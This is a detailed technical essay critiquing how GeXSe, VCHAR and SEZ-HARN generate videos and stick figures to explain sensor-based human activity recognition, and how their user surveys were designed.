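The Opportunity data set shows why the two losses conflict. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *OPPORTUNITY Activity Recognition* (2012), four people wore sensors in a room that simulated a studio flat. In one part of the recording, they performed a fixed sequence of actions 20 times, including opening and closing two doors and three drawers at different heights. "Open door 1" and "open door 2" are separate labels, so the encoder has to tell them apart. But their descriptions differ by only one digit, so XLNet probably gives them almost the same embedding, and L_repr trains the encoder to do the same.

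Suppose the two embeddings are (0.50, 0.20) and (0.52, 0.20), and the encoder mistakes door 2 for door 1. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 and outputs the embedding for door 1. L_class is then 3.00, but L_repr is (0.02² + 0²)/2 = 0.0002, so nearly all the pressure to distinguish the doors comes from L_class. The encoder can keep both losses low because its two outputs share most of their layers but have separate final ones. The shared layers can keep the difference between the doors, and the final layers for the embedding can discard it.

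The encoder distinguishes the doors well, with F1 scores of 0.93 for opening door 1 and 0.91 for opening door 2. But the decoder receives only the embedding, so the two clips probably look much the same. Sun and colleagues want similar activities to merge in this way so that the system can represent them consistently across different sensors and data sets. The difference might still matter to a daughter whose father has dementia, if door 1 leads to the garden and door 2 to the street. The video doesn't show which door was opened, but a caption could display the encoder's prediction, which is usually correct.

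The clip of a hand on a door handle also cannot show how the encoder told the doors apart. The encoder's input includes magnetometer readings, which depend on the direction the wearer is facing, and *Opportunity++*, an extended version of the data set with video, describes a typical route that people took through the repeated sequence. The encoder may therefore have recognised each door partly by compass direction, which would not work in a home with a different layout. A heat map could reveal this by marking the magnetometer channels.

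### What the scene takes from the signal

To make the clip show the right activity, GeXSe uses classifier guidance, a method that Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) developed for still images in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. It needs an extra classifier that can recognise the content of noisy images. At each denoising step, this classifier calculates how to change the pixels to make the desired label more probable, and the program nudges the picture in that direction. If v is the noisy video at a given step and y the activity, the direction of the change is

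∇ log p(v | y) = ∇ log p(v) + s × ∇ log p(y | v).

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term on the right makes the video look more like a real video, and the second makes it look more like the activity. The scale s sets the strength of the second term. Suppose two videos are equally realistic, and the classifier gives "running" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Guidance makes the first 1.5 times as likely as the second when s = 1, and about 7.6 times (1.5⁵) as likely when s = 5. Dhariwal and Nichol found that a higher scale produces images that are more faithful to the label but less varied.

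This helps if the aim is a recognisable picture. But the extra classifier classifies the video as it is generated, not the sensor signal, so a high scale makes the video look more like typical running whether the sensor evidence for running was overwhelming or barely sufficient.

The signal can affect the scene only through the embedding, and training removes most of what is specific to one recording. If all windows of running have the same description, they have the same target embedding, so L_repr penalises the encoder for any difference between the embeddings of a slow jogger and a sprinter. A perfectly trained encoder would give both the same embedding, and the scene would then depend only on the activity and on chance. It would give the user no evidence beyond the label.

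When a window of sensor data could show more than one activity, the output that minimises squared error is the average of the possible targets, weighted by their probabilities. If a window has a 70% chance of being sitting and a 30% chance of being standing, the best embedding is 0.7 times the one for sitting plus 0.3 times the one for standing. This mixture reflects the system's uncertainty, which a relative would want to know about. But the decoder learned from descriptions of definite activities, and guidance pushes it towards clear examples. It would probably produce a sharp picture of someone sitting, or perhaps an odd mixture of the two activities, and viewers would not recognise either as a sign of doubt.

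Kundu and colleagues classify GeXSe as an intrinsic method, meaning that the explanation is built into the recognition model, and write that such methods yield more faithful explanations. GeXSe fits this category only loosely, because its activity labels do not depend on the video clip. The encoder would output the same labels if the decoder were removed.

### Heart, temperature bar and playback speed

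Sun and colleagues add sensor information to the scene using fixed rules, which they call symbolic reasoning. The encoder gives each sensor channel an activation between 0 and 1, and each rule turns an activation into a visible cue. A heart icon pulses faster or slower, a red bar in the corner rises or falls to show temperature, and the whole clip plays faster or slower to show acceleration. Because these rules work on the finished video, developers can add or change them without retraining the decoder.

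Suppose two people climb stairs and the encoder labels both correctly, so the decoder produces the same 48-frame clip for each. The table uses invented rules and activations to show how the overlay could distinguish them.

| Cue | Rule for activation a | First climber | Second climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart icon | 60 + 60a pulses per minute | a = 0.8, 108 pulses | a = 0.4, 84 pulses |
| Temperature bar | a × full height | a = 0.3, 30% | a = 0.3, 30% |
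| Playback speed | 24 × (0.5 + a) frames per second | a = 0.6, 26.4 frames | a = 0.2, 16.8 frames |

The first clip lasts 1.8 seconds and the second 2.9 seconds. Viewers can immediately see that the first climb was more vigorous, and this difference comes from the sensors. Unlike the scene, the overlay changes with the signal even if the label stays the same.

But the cues are not measurements. If the person in the clip climbs four steps, the first climber appears to take 2.2 steps per second and the second 1.4, but the decoder generated those steps, so neither figure is a real climber's pace. Similarly, a viewer could easily mistake 108 pulses per minute for the first climber's heart rate. Showing the actual reading as a number next to the icon would prevent this mistake.

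A single playback speed also represents many channels. In PAMAP2, the data set with heart rate and temperature, the 36 channels included readings from motion sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. A slower clip does not show whether the hand or the ankle was responsible.

A more basic problem is that Sun and colleagues treat activations as two different quantities. In explaining the rules, they describe activations as a measure of how much each sensor contributed to the encoder's output. In explaining their survey, they expect a higher input, such as more acceleration, to produce a stronger cue. A woman lying in bed may have a heart rate of 55, and this low reading may be the main reason the encoder classified her activity as "lying". The heart icon will pulse quickly if it shows contribution, but slowly if it shows the reading. Most viewers would assume that a fast pulse means a fast heartbeat,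 so contribution should be shown differently, for example by making the icon brighter.

### Clips for wrong labels

Sun and colleagues tested the encoder on people whose data it had not trained on. The table compares its average F1 scores with those of the best of six other models.

| Data set | Activities | GeXSe | Best other model | Weakest activity for GeXSe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-HAR (phone at the waist) | 6 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Standing, 0.88 |
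| PAMAP2 (hand, chest and ankle) | 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Standing, 0.76 |
| Opportunity (studio flat) | 17 | 0.83 | 0.78 | Closing drawer 1, 0.53 |

GeXSe does clearly better than the others only on Opportunity, the data set where similar activities are hardest to separate. It still has trouble with drawers, averaging an F1 score of 0.69 across the six activities of opening and closing them. The encoder detects 48% of the real cases of closing drawer 1, and 60% of its detections of that activity are correct. If GeXSe made a clip for each of these detections, 40 out of 100 clips would explain an activity that did not happen.

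Better sensors might have prevented some of these errors. The room had switches on drawers 2 and 3 that could show whether they were closed, half open or fully open, but Sun and colleagues used only the inertial measurement units worn on the body. Those units record similar motion whichever drawer a person pushes shut. An event chart based on the switches would be duller than a video, but it would show which drawer moved.

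How likely a viewer is to notice an error depends on which activities the encoder confused. If it mistakes drawer 2 for drawer 1, the clip of a person closing a drawer still looks right, because the embeddings for the two drawers are close. If it mistakes opening for closing, the clip may show the opposite of what happened. The person who opened the drawer would notice, but a relative in another city would have no reason to doubt the clip.

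Confusing sitting with standing changes the picture much more. In UCI-HAR, the encoder misses 21% of the windows in which people stood, and 17% of the windows it labels "sitting" show some other activity. If the embedding is wrong in the same way as the label, GeXSe will generate a person who is clearly sitting. This is a serious error for a doctor who wants to know how long a patient spends standing, and the clip makes it look like camera footage. The overlay is unlikely to help, because people move little in either position and a slow clip fits both.

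The overlay could expose other errors. If the icon shows the heart rate reading, a resting rate next to a person running would look suspicious. Playback speed is less suitable for this. A slowed-down clip of a runner looks like slow motion, and few viewers would conclude from it that the person was not running.

The label and the clip can also disagree, because they come from separate outputs of the encoder. The label might be "standing" while the embedding produces a clip of someone sitting. If viewers see the label beside the clip, such a mismatch could be a useful warning, like the disagreement between two detection methods in the smart-home study by Fiori and colleagues. Sun and colleagues could check how often the label and clip disagree, and whether they disagree more often when the label is wrong.

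### What the surveys asked

Sun and colleagues evaluated the 2023 version with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. It does not measure whether each clip shows the correct activity. A program that generated realistic clips of running whenever someone was vacuuming could still score well, as long as the whole set contained a realistic mix of activities.

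For the revised version, the researchers argue that the usual tests of explanations do not apply to a system that combines sensor data with video, so they rely on people's judgements instead. They recruited 60 people with different backgrounds, in person and online, and split them into two groups of 30. Each group took a different survey, and together they gave about 900 valid responses, or 15 per person.

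The preference survey compared GeXSe with Grad-CAM and LIME. Participants looked at representations of activities with highlights from each method and rated how distinguishable and interpretable the activities were, on a scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". GeXSe had the highest median rating. Ratings varied widely for GeXSe and Grad-CAM, and less for LIME. As with DeXAR++, the researchers published the ratings only as box plots.

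The result is plausible, but the question favours GeXSe. A video of a person climbing stairs is bound to make the activity easier to recognise than a highlighted sensor signal. Grad-CAM and LIME are meant to explain the label, not to depict the activity. A fairer comparison would include a stock video of each activity, chosen using only the label. If people rated the stock videos just as highly, their preference for GeXSe would come from the video format, and the generator would have added nothing they valued.

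The visibility survey tested the overlay by showing participants a baseline video and others with changed inputs, then asking how much they agreed that the changes were visible. Median agreement was higher for UCI-HAR and Opportunity, where only the playback speed changed, than for PAMAP2, where the heart icon and temperature bar could also change. Responses for PAMAP2 were also more spread out. Sun and colleagues suggest that more types of sensors and activities lead to more varied interpretations. For designers, this suggests that each additional cue can make the others harder to read.

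However, this survey measured whether people thought they saw a change, not whether they were right. The researchers could have measured accuracy by asking which of two videos had the higher acceleration, or by including pairs with no change. Also, a viewer who notices that a clip has sped up may not understand that the speed represents acceleration, let alone how acceleration affected the label.

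Sun and colleagues present GeXSe as "promoting user understanding and trust". The closest measure of understanding in either survey was a rating of how interpretable the activities were, which did not test comprehension. Neither survey included a question about trust, and no participant had to decide whether to believe a detection.

The usual tests could still apply to GeXSe. A deletion test on the accelerometer channels would show whether a high activation in the overlay means a large contribution to the label. Researchers could test the scene with the real footage in *Opportunity++*. Participants would watch a generated clip of someone opening a drawer, then pick the recording it explains from four with the same label. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A higher score would show that the clip contains information from the signal beyond the label, and comparing scores with and without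 the overlay would show whether that information comes from the overlay or the scene.

### Slow generation and frames that do not match

Sun and colleagues name slow generation as one of GeXSe's main limits. Their diffusion model needs 500 denoising steps, which takes too long for a system meant to respond during an activity. This limit now matters much less. Dhariwal and Nichol had already produced good still images in as few as 25 steps, and *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that makes a frame in 36 milliseconds on a single B200, a powerful data-centre chip. At that rate, a three-second clip of 72 frames would take 2.6 seconds. Someone would still have to train such a model to work from activity embeddings, and most homes would have to send their data to a server.

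Sun and colleagues also report that some frames do not accurately represent the description given to the decoder, a problem that faster generation does not solve. These errors add to the encoder's. When the encoder detects someone closing the dishwasher, it is right 69% of the time. Suppose the decoder also gets 5% of its clips wrong, for instance by showing the door opening. Out of 100 clips, 31 would start from a wrong label, and most of those would look convincing. About three others would start from a correct label but show the wrong thing. A viewer who spots a strange clip cannot tell whether the sensor model or the video model made the mistake, and may lose trust in a correct detection.

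GeXSe also recognises only a limited set of activities, one at a time, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people often do several things at once. Many everyday activities consist of a series of steps, such as making a sandwich, which takes far longer than a three-second window. The Rutgers researchers turned to these longer activities in a later system, *VCHAR* (Sun, Salami Pargoo and colleagues, 2024).

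## VCHAR, which shows an activity as a sequence of video clips

VCHAR recognises complex activities, which consist of several shorter actions. Making coffee, for example, can include opening a drawer and closing a door. Sun and colleagues designed the system to show a row of video clips, one for each action it detects, with the name of the complex activity above them.

The row of clips lets viewers check the label against the steps shown, which a single GeXSe clip does not. One published example shows someone adding, cutting and mixing food under the label "making cereal". A viewer may wonder why cereal needs cutting, which they would not have asked from the label alone. The person could be slicing a banana, or the model could have made a mistake.

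### Records that leave out the times

A model usually learns to recognise actions from recordings in which someone has marked when each action started and ended. Marking these times takes a lot of work, and the marks are often wrong. *X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found inaccurate start and end times in public data sets.

Recordings from everyday settings often don't include the times of individual actions. One data set that Sun and colleagues used covers four people preparing food. Each 30-second segment comes with a list such as "add, cut, open, making cereal", which doesn't include when the cutting began or how long it lasted. With nine possible actions, there are 84 sets of three, so a model would need a great many examples to learn each set separately.

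X-CHAR, the closest rival to VCHAR, doesn't require the times of the actions but does require their order. VCHAR requires only a list of the actions, so it can be used with more data, but order can matter. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of hygienic restroom use, which means using the toilet, flushing it and then washing one's hands. If someone washes their hands first, the list of actions is the same. VCHAR might still label the two cases differently, because its network processes the signal in time order, but the list would not explain why.

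### How VCHAR learns from a list

VCHAR's encoder takes a window of sensor data and gives two outputs, a probability for each action and a label for the complex activity. Training minimises a combined loss:

L = α × L_atomic + β × L_complex

As in GeXSe's loss, α and β are weights, and L_complex is the cross-entropy of the label, in this case the complex activity. L_atomic is a mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of the actions are from the true ones:

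L_atomic = (1/N) × [p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_N ln(p_N/q_N)]

N is the number of possible actions, p is an action's true share, and q is its predicted share. Suppose there are four possible actions and the record lists the first two, so the true shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The encoder predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Each of the first two actions contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.112, and the other two contribute nothing because their true shares are 0. The sum is 0.223, and dividing by four gives a loss of about 0.056, compared with 0 for a perfect prediction.

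If a record has no times, the simplest choice is to give every listed action an equal share, as in this example. The encoder then learns which actions occurred but not how long they took. Two seconds of opening a packet and twenty seconds of pouring would each count as 0.5.

The calculation works only if the predicted shares add up to 1. Otherwise, the encoder could lower the loss by giving every action a high value, since the formula has no direct penalty for actions that did not occur. But the paper's example output is (0.95, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05), which adds up to 1.9. These numbers look like separate probabilities that each action occurred rather than shares, so it is unclear what the encoder's outputs mean.

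The actions also may not be the reason for the label. Sun and colleagues write that the action probabilities determine the complex activity, but they also describe a final layer that combines all the earlier analysis. If this layer receives other features, it could recognise making coffee from the way a person stands at the counter. The clips of doors and drawers might then show real events that had little effect on the label. X-CHAR reduces this risk by passing its data through a layer of named actions before it classifies the complex activity.

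### From a detection to a clip

Suppose the encoder detects someone opening a door as part of making coffee. Software uses gradients, much as Grad-CAM does, to calculate how much each sensor contributed. In the paper's example, the values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the highest is from the sensor on the arm. A fixed template turns the results into a prompt that describes someone opening the door while making coffee, and it selects the arm for a yellow highlight. The video model then generates a matching clip at 24 frames per second. The clip's width on the screen shows the action's estimated duration.

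| Part of the display | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Actions and complex activity | The encoder's output for this window |
| Yellow body part | The sensor with the largest calculated contribution |
| Width of each clip | An estimate based on the encoder's weights |
| Person, room and movement | The video model and the videos it learned from |

The yellow highlight has a clearer meaning than GeXSe's pulsing heart, which could represent a reading or a contribution. But it marks only the sensor with the highest value, even if that sensor has 0.80 and another has 0.79. Each value is also an average over the sensor's channels, which can hide a decisive channel. If one channel is 0.9 and eight others are 0.1, the average is 0.19, so a sensor with 0.3 on all nine channels would get the highlight instead.

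In one published example, a person opens a fridge and their left foot is highlighted in yellow. This could be a faithful explanation, because people step towards a fridge before they open it. But it is hard to check, because the paper's description of the data mentions only sensors on the arms and back. Many viewers would probably assume that yellow marks the part of the body that moved most. The video model also generates the highlight, so it could colour the wrong foot. Ordinary software could avoid that error by marking the sensor on a simple body diagram beside the clip.

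The widths are even less certain. Sun and colleagues estimate them from the weights that connect an action's output to the moments in the window. These weights are fixed after training, so the widths can differ between recordings only if the calculation also uses the activations for the current window. The researchers did not test the widths, although the Opportunity data set includes the true start and end times of the actions. Viewers would naturally read the clips from left to right as a sequence of events, so errors in the estimated times could put the actions in the wrong order.

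### One video for a new activity

The video model builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can already depict people and kitchens. Sun and colleagues first trained it further on the kinds of scenes they needed. To add a new activity, they used one-shot tuning, a method from *Tune-A-Video* (2022) that needs only one captioned video.

An image generator can draw a person opening a dishwasher, but the person and the kitchen may change between frames if it draws each one separately. *Tune-A-Video* addresses this through attention, the part of the network that lets one area of a picture influence another. Each frame can draw on the first frame and the one just before it, which keeps the appearance consistent. Letting each frame draw on all the others would be more thorough but much slower, since a 24-frame clip would need 576 links instead of 48. Training changes only some of the attention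 weights, so the model keeps most of what it learned earlier.

The movement comes from the example video through a process called inversion. VCHAR's denoising method, DDIM, can also run in reverse, from a finished video back to noise that would roughly reproduce it. The model starts from this noise but follows a new prompt:

new video = D(sample(invert(E(V₀)), T*))

V₀ is the example video, E compresses it into latent space, T* is the new prompt and D turns the result back into pixels. *Tune-A-Video* uses this method to replace a skier with Spider-Man while keeping the skier's movements. In VCHAR, it lets the developers change the description of a kitchen activity while keeping the movement in the example video.

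During tuning, Sun and colleagues add masks that mark regions of the video, such as the foot. Prompts describe what these regions should show, and the model learns to colour the right place when it later gets a similar prompt. Tuning takes 500 steps and about 30 minutes on a workstation graphics card. Teaching the general model a new visual feature takes 10,000 steps and about 48 hours on a data-centre chip.

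This is convenient for developers, but the clip doesn't show the resident's own movement. If the example shows someone pulling a fridge open briskly with the right hand, later clips will probably show much the same, even if the resident struggled with the door. *Video Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes later methods that reproduce the example video more accurately, but they would not bring the clip closer to what the resident did.

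The template also allows only a limited number of prompts. Opportunity has 17 actions and four complex activities, so if the highlight can be on either arm or either foot, there are 17 × 4 × 4 = 272 combinations. Developers could generate these clips in advance and check each one by hand. This would remove the wait for 100 denoising steps, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation, and prevent many errors by the video model. The resident would lose no information, because the action, the activity and the highlight are all that the clips convey from the sensors.

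### How often the labels are right

Sun and colleagues tested VCHAR on three data sets. Opportunity contains kitchen and household activities, and the Cooking data set contains the 30-second segments described above. For FallAllD, 15 people aged 21 to 53 wore sensors on the neck, wrist and waist. On this data set, VCHAR had to distinguish falls from normal activities. The table compares VCHAR's scores with those of the best of the other models.

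| Data set | Complex activities, F1: VCHAR | Best other model | Atomic score: VCHAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0.846 | 0.836 (X-CHAR) | 0.605 | 0.674 (X-CHAR) |
| Cooking | 0.820 | 0.814 (ConvLSTM) | 0.521 | 0.446 (PEMM) |
| FallAllD | 0.866 | 0.839 (ConvLSTM) | 0.815 | 0.777 (PEMM) |

The gains for complex activities are small, and the Opportunity result depends on a single test person. PEMM, a model that learns the actions by minimising squared error, is a more useful comparison. On complex activities, PEMM did worse than ConvLSTM, which does not detect actions, while VCHAR did slightly better than ConvLSTM. This suggests that a network with a suitable loss function can learn to list actions without losing accuracy on the complex activity. X-CHAR could not run on the other two data sets because they lack the order of the actions.

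VCHAR did worse on some activities than its averages suggest. It recognised only 66% of the segments in which people were making cereal. For the remaining segments, a relative would see the wrong complex activity named above the clips.

The atomic score is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues describe it as the proportion of actions that the model identifies correctly with enough confidence, but the formula they print is

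atomic score = (number of detected actions with confidence above 0.4) / (number of detected actions).

The printed formula measures only confidence and does not include the true label. If a model detects four actions with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05, it scores 2/4 = 0.5, whether all four actions happened or none did. A model that was confidently wrong every time would score 1. The researchers may have checked the labels in their actual calculation.

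The threshold causes a further problem if the outputs are shares that add up to 1. If a segment contains three actions, each with a true share of 0.33, a perfect prediction stays below the 0.4 threshold for every action and scores 0. The threshold makes more sense if the outputs are separate probabilities, but the loss is better suited to shares.

If the score measures correct actions, as the description says, many rows of clips would contain a mistake. At 0.521, all three clips in a cooking sequence would be right only about 14% of the time (0.521³), assuming the errors are independent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects actions less accurately than one trained with precise labels. A relative would therefore often see a realistic video of something that never happened, even when the complex activity shown above it was correct.

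### How people rated the clips

To find out how non-experts would respond, the researchers had 100 people evaluate the displays for each data set. Each person answered six questions, for a total of 1,800 responses. Most participants came from online platforms, and about a third had a high-school diploma and no degree. The researchers asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, in steps as small as 0.25, based on how much a display improved their understanding. The ratings therefore combine liking with self-rated understanding.

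Three of the questions were about how well the display described the model's output. VCHAR had the highest median ratings on all three datasets, with 3.88 for Opportunity, 4.37 for Cooking and 4.5 for FallAllD. The other three questions were about how well the display explained the model's decision, and VCHAR's medians were 4.2, 3.8 and 4.5, in the same order. Sun and colleagues call these results comparable to Grad-CAM's, but also write that VCHAR scored higher. They published the other methods' ratings only as box plots and reported no significance test, so how much higher VCHAR scored is uncertain.

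The two alternatives for describing the output were much less polished than VCHAR's video clips. One was an adapted version of DeXAR, with some text and a heat map of when each action might have occurred. It did not name the complex activity, which was the main thing participants needed to know. DeXAR's own developers had also stopped showing people full semantic images because they expected them to be confusing. The other alternative was a plain text list of the detected actions and the complex activity, without times.

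The survey compared VCHAR's explanation of the decision with a Grad-CAM heat map of the sensors and a SHAP display that marked parts of the raw signals. VCHAR showed a person with a body part coloured yellow, the names of the activities and a written explanation of which sensor mattered most. Participants may have preferred the words, the body or the video, and these effects cannot be separated in the survey. A drawing of a body with the same caption might have done just as well.

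Sun and colleagues did not compare VCHAR's explanations with those of X-CHAR, the most interesting rival. X-CHAR shows the detected actions in order and adds a similar sequence that would have led to a different label. Jeyakumar and colleagues had already asked 75 people to choose between pairs of explanations of complex activities, in a survey that also included DeXAR and an unordered list of actions. People chose X-CHAR over other displays of named actions 75.6% to 84.8% of the time, depending on the data set, and over heat maps and similar examples 71.8% to 88.4% of the time. People evidently like an ordered list of named steps even without video. Sun and colleagues could have tested whether video adds to this appeal by including X-CHAR's explanations for the Opportunity data set, on which they had already run the model.

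### Why a high rating is not enough

Clips that people rate highly may raise their trust in the system without helping them judge it. Truss and colleagues compared explanation graphics with and without added text. People whose self-rated understanding rose more with the text also tended to gain more trust, and this link accounted for about 94% of the average rise in trust. If VCHAR's clips work the same way, people who feel they understand an activity will also trust the detection, even when it is wrong.

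*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found this kind of harm in an experiment with language models. Participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. They rated explanations generated separately, after the answer, as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The more convincing these explanations were, the worse participants became at detecting wrong answers. VCHAR's video model also works from a finished result, and its clips look equally realistic whether or not the action happened.

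*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that people are more satisfied with an explanation than without one, whatever its quality. There is also little reason to expect ratings to show which displays people understand best. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings correlated with test scores only in the group whose heat maps were fully correct. Nobody has shown that VCHAR's highlights and widths are correct, so its ratings are a particularly weak guide to comprehension.

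### A test for activity videos

A better study would ask people to find mistakes. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) took a similar approach, asking 150 online workers to guess which wrong labels a model had predicted. Visual explanations reduced their average accuracy by roughly 10%, which a satisfaction survey could not have detected.

For VCHAR, researchers could use the Opportunity dataset, which has true labels and times for the actions. The test person's data gave 1,299 windows, and with an F1 score of 0.846, the model probably assigned the wrong complex activity to roughly 200 of them. Researchers could therefore use these real mistakes instead of inventing some. They should choose windows at random from both the correct and incorrect detections, because hand-picked examples may have unusually sensible explanations.

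Participants would take the role of a relative and see one of four displays:

- the name of the complex activity only
- the name with a written list of the detected actions, their estimated times and the most important sensor
- the name with VCHAR's clips
- the name with clips that depend only on the complex activity, so that every detection of making coffee comes with the same row

The last display is a placebo that looks as good as VCHAR's but adds no information to the label. Comparing VCHAR with the label alone would not be enough, because Shymanski and colleagues cite a study in which empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. If people did no better with VCHAR's clips than with the placebo, the information from the sensors would not have helped them. If they did no better with the clips than with the written list, the video would have added nothing.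 All four displays should have the same layout and equally careful wording.

Participants would first practise on 20 detections and learn after each one what had really happened. This would give them a chance to notice, for instance, that detections of making coffee are often wrong when no drawer is open. They would then judge 24 new detections, half of them wrong, without feedback. For each one, they would decide whether to accept it or phone to check, first after seeing the label and again after seeing the full display. They would also answer questions such as these:

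| Question | How researchers know the answer |
|---|---|
| Which of these actions really happened? | The data set's labels |
| Which action lasted longest? | The recorded start and end times |
| Would the label change without the yellow sensor? | They blank that sensor and run the model again |
| Did the sensors record the colour of the fridge? | The list of sensors |

The second question would test whether the widths mislead people, the third whether they understand the highlight, and the last whether they mistake the video for camera footage. Each question should include the option "cannot tell from this display", because people often draw conclusions that an explanation does not support.

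As with the hundred fall alerts, the main result would be the share of wrong detections that people reject minus the share of right detections they reject. The number of correct decisions would not reflect everyday use, because half of the test detections are wrong.

Such a study would not have to be very large. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong detections that people reject, researchers would need about 384 independent judgements per group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so more are needed when each person makes several. If each person judges 12 wrong detections and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, each group needs about 807 judgements, or 68 people. The four groups would need 272 people in total, fewer than the 300 places in the VCHAR survey.

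A second task could test whether people can recognise a bad model. Researchers could adapt the three-classifier test by Zhang and colleagues, using three versions of VCHAR's encoder that give the same labels, and the same video model for all three. The clips would then be equally sharp, so participants could recognise a bad model only from the detected actions, the widths and the highlights.

### Work since VCHAR

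Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand VCHAR's clips. *An AI-Based System Utilizing IoT-Enabled Ambient Sensors and LLMs* (2024) differs from VCHAR in that it detects simple activities from a box of room sensors and uses GPT-4 to work out the complex activity. The box samples sound too rarely for anyone to reconstruct a conversation from the data, which matters in an older person's home. The researchers left user studies with more participants for future work.

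In their 2026 review, Kundu and colleagues discuss only two systems under generative explanations of human activity, GeXSe and SEZ-HARN, which shows movement as a skeleton. They also find that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. VCHAR's developers planned to make action detection more accurate and video generation faster. Of these two changes, only more accurate detection would reduce the number of false clips.

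## Stick figures from motion sensors and photographs from WiFi

VCHAR's clips show a face, clothes and a kitchen that no sensor detected. A stick figure leaves these out, so it seems a safer way to show people what a model detected. *SEZ-HARN* (De Silva, Wickramanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses stick figures to explain the output of a model that recognises activities from motion sensors worn on the body. *High-resolution efficient image generation from WiFi CSI* (Ramesh and Nishio, 2025) instead turns WiFi signals into realistic images of a person in a room. These images contain far more detail that no sensor measured, but viewers can also learn more from them about what the person was doing.

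### Recognising an activity from videos alone

Developers rarely have sensor recordings of every activity they want to recognise, but videos of most activities are easy to find. SEZ-HARN uses videos to recognise activities missing from its sensor training data, a task called zero-shot recognition. For most of their tests, De Silva and colleagues collected ten videos of each activity from sites such as YouTube. A video network converted each video into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists is the activity's vector, v. A second network processes a window of sensor data forwards and backwards and outputs another list, f. During training, it learns to produce an f close to the correct activity's v.

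The model then scores each activity k by how far f extends in the direction of that activity's vector:

score_k = (f · v_k) / ‖v_k‖

Suppose f is (2, 1), the vector for climbing stairs is (4, 3) and the vector for lying down is (0, 2). Climbing stairs then scores 11/5 = 2.2 and lying down scores 2/2 = 1, which the model converts into probabilities of 77% and 23%. The model can score climbing stairs without having trained on sensor data from anyone doing it, because the movement resembles walking, which it has trained on.

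The method has trouble with very similar activities. In one test, the average sensor vectors for climbing and descending stairs had a cosine similarity that rounded to 1.0, so the model probably could barely distinguish them.

Accuracy on new activities averaged 76.4% on the DaLiAc data set, 55.2% on PAMAP2, 46.7% on MHEALTH and 32.5% on UTD-MHAD. These results are close to or better than those of comparable models without explanations. But each MHEALTH test had only three new activities, so guessing among them would be right 33% of the time. Because so many labels are wrong, what the stick figure shows in those cases is important.

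### A stranger's movements

A third network, the decoder, turns f into a moving figure. To train it, De Silva and colleagues picked a random video of the activity, and software located the person's joints in each frame. They kept 12 key points and trained the decoder to reproduce their movement:

L_R = ‖h_f − h_c‖ + ‖h_v − h_c‖

Here h_c is the movement in the video, h_f is the figure the decoder makes from the sensor data, and h_v is the figure it makes from the activity's vector alone. The decoder is trained to match both figures to h_c, which usually comes from an online video of someone other than the wearer. If one wearer walks briskly and another limps, the loss does not train the decoder to draw them differently.

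Even the figure's speed means little, because the researchers fitted each action into a fixed length of time. For "playing soccer", they chose videos of a goalkeeper jumping sideways, so a wearer who was dribbling a ball could see a figure making that jump instead. Kundu and colleagues describe SEZ-HARN's videos as specific to each instance of an activity. The decoder does receive f, which varies between recordings, but it is not trained to show that variation accurately.

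Other systems draw stick figures that follow the person being observed. *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (2018) describes a network that estimates posture from radio reflections. During training, a camera recorded the same people at the same time, so the network learned from their actual postures. Its stick figure is an estimate of the observed person's posture, while SEZ-HARN's is closer to an illustration of the activity, but viewers could not tell this from the figures alone.

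### What the tests of the figures measured

When an activity is new to the model, De Silva and colleagues expect the figure to resemble a known activity from the same group, not to show the new one exactly. The figure for "ascending stairs" might resemble walking, for example, which shows how the model applied what it had learned. To test this, they found the training video most similar to each figure using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two movements in time so that they line up as well as possible. They then checked whether that video belonged to the same group as the model's label.

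| Data set | Figure fits the label's group when the label is right | Figure fits the label's group when the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DaLiAc | 95.8% | 50.2% |
| MHEALTH | 92.3% | 66.6% |
| PAMAP2 | 87.8% | 73.3% |
| UTD-MHAD | 57.1% | 31.4% |

De Silva and colleagues want both percentages to be high, since an explanation should agree with the model's output. But a user who wants to catch mistakes is better off if the second, agreement with wrong labels, is low. On DaLiAc, the figure clashed with about 4% of the right labels and 50% of the wrong ones, so a clash would be a useful warning. On PAMAP2, it clashed with 12% of the right labels and 27% of the wrong ones, so the warning would be much weaker.

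Software detected these clashes, but people might miss them. Viewers would also need to know that a walking figure is normal for "ascending stairs". If the model confuses two activities in the same group, such as going up and down stairs, there may be no clash to notice.

The researchers measured realism with the discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the length of the shortest lead that would let a person and a dog each follow a fixed path to its end without turning back. The average distance between a figure and the most similar training video was 0.36 to 0.51 on three data sets and 7.97 on UTD-MHAD. The measure does not test whether the figure moves like the wearer, because a decoder that replayed a training video would score a perfect 0.

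De Silva and colleagues also showed 13 figures to 53 volunteers, who ranged from beginners in machine learning to researchers. Most were undergraduates, and all were aged 18 to 40. The volunteers assigned each figure to one of five groups of activities and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They did well on every group except house chores, where most answers were wrong. People who answered correctly had an average confidence of around 4. The paper does not give the confidence of those who answered incorrectly, so it is unclear whether they were less sure of their answers.

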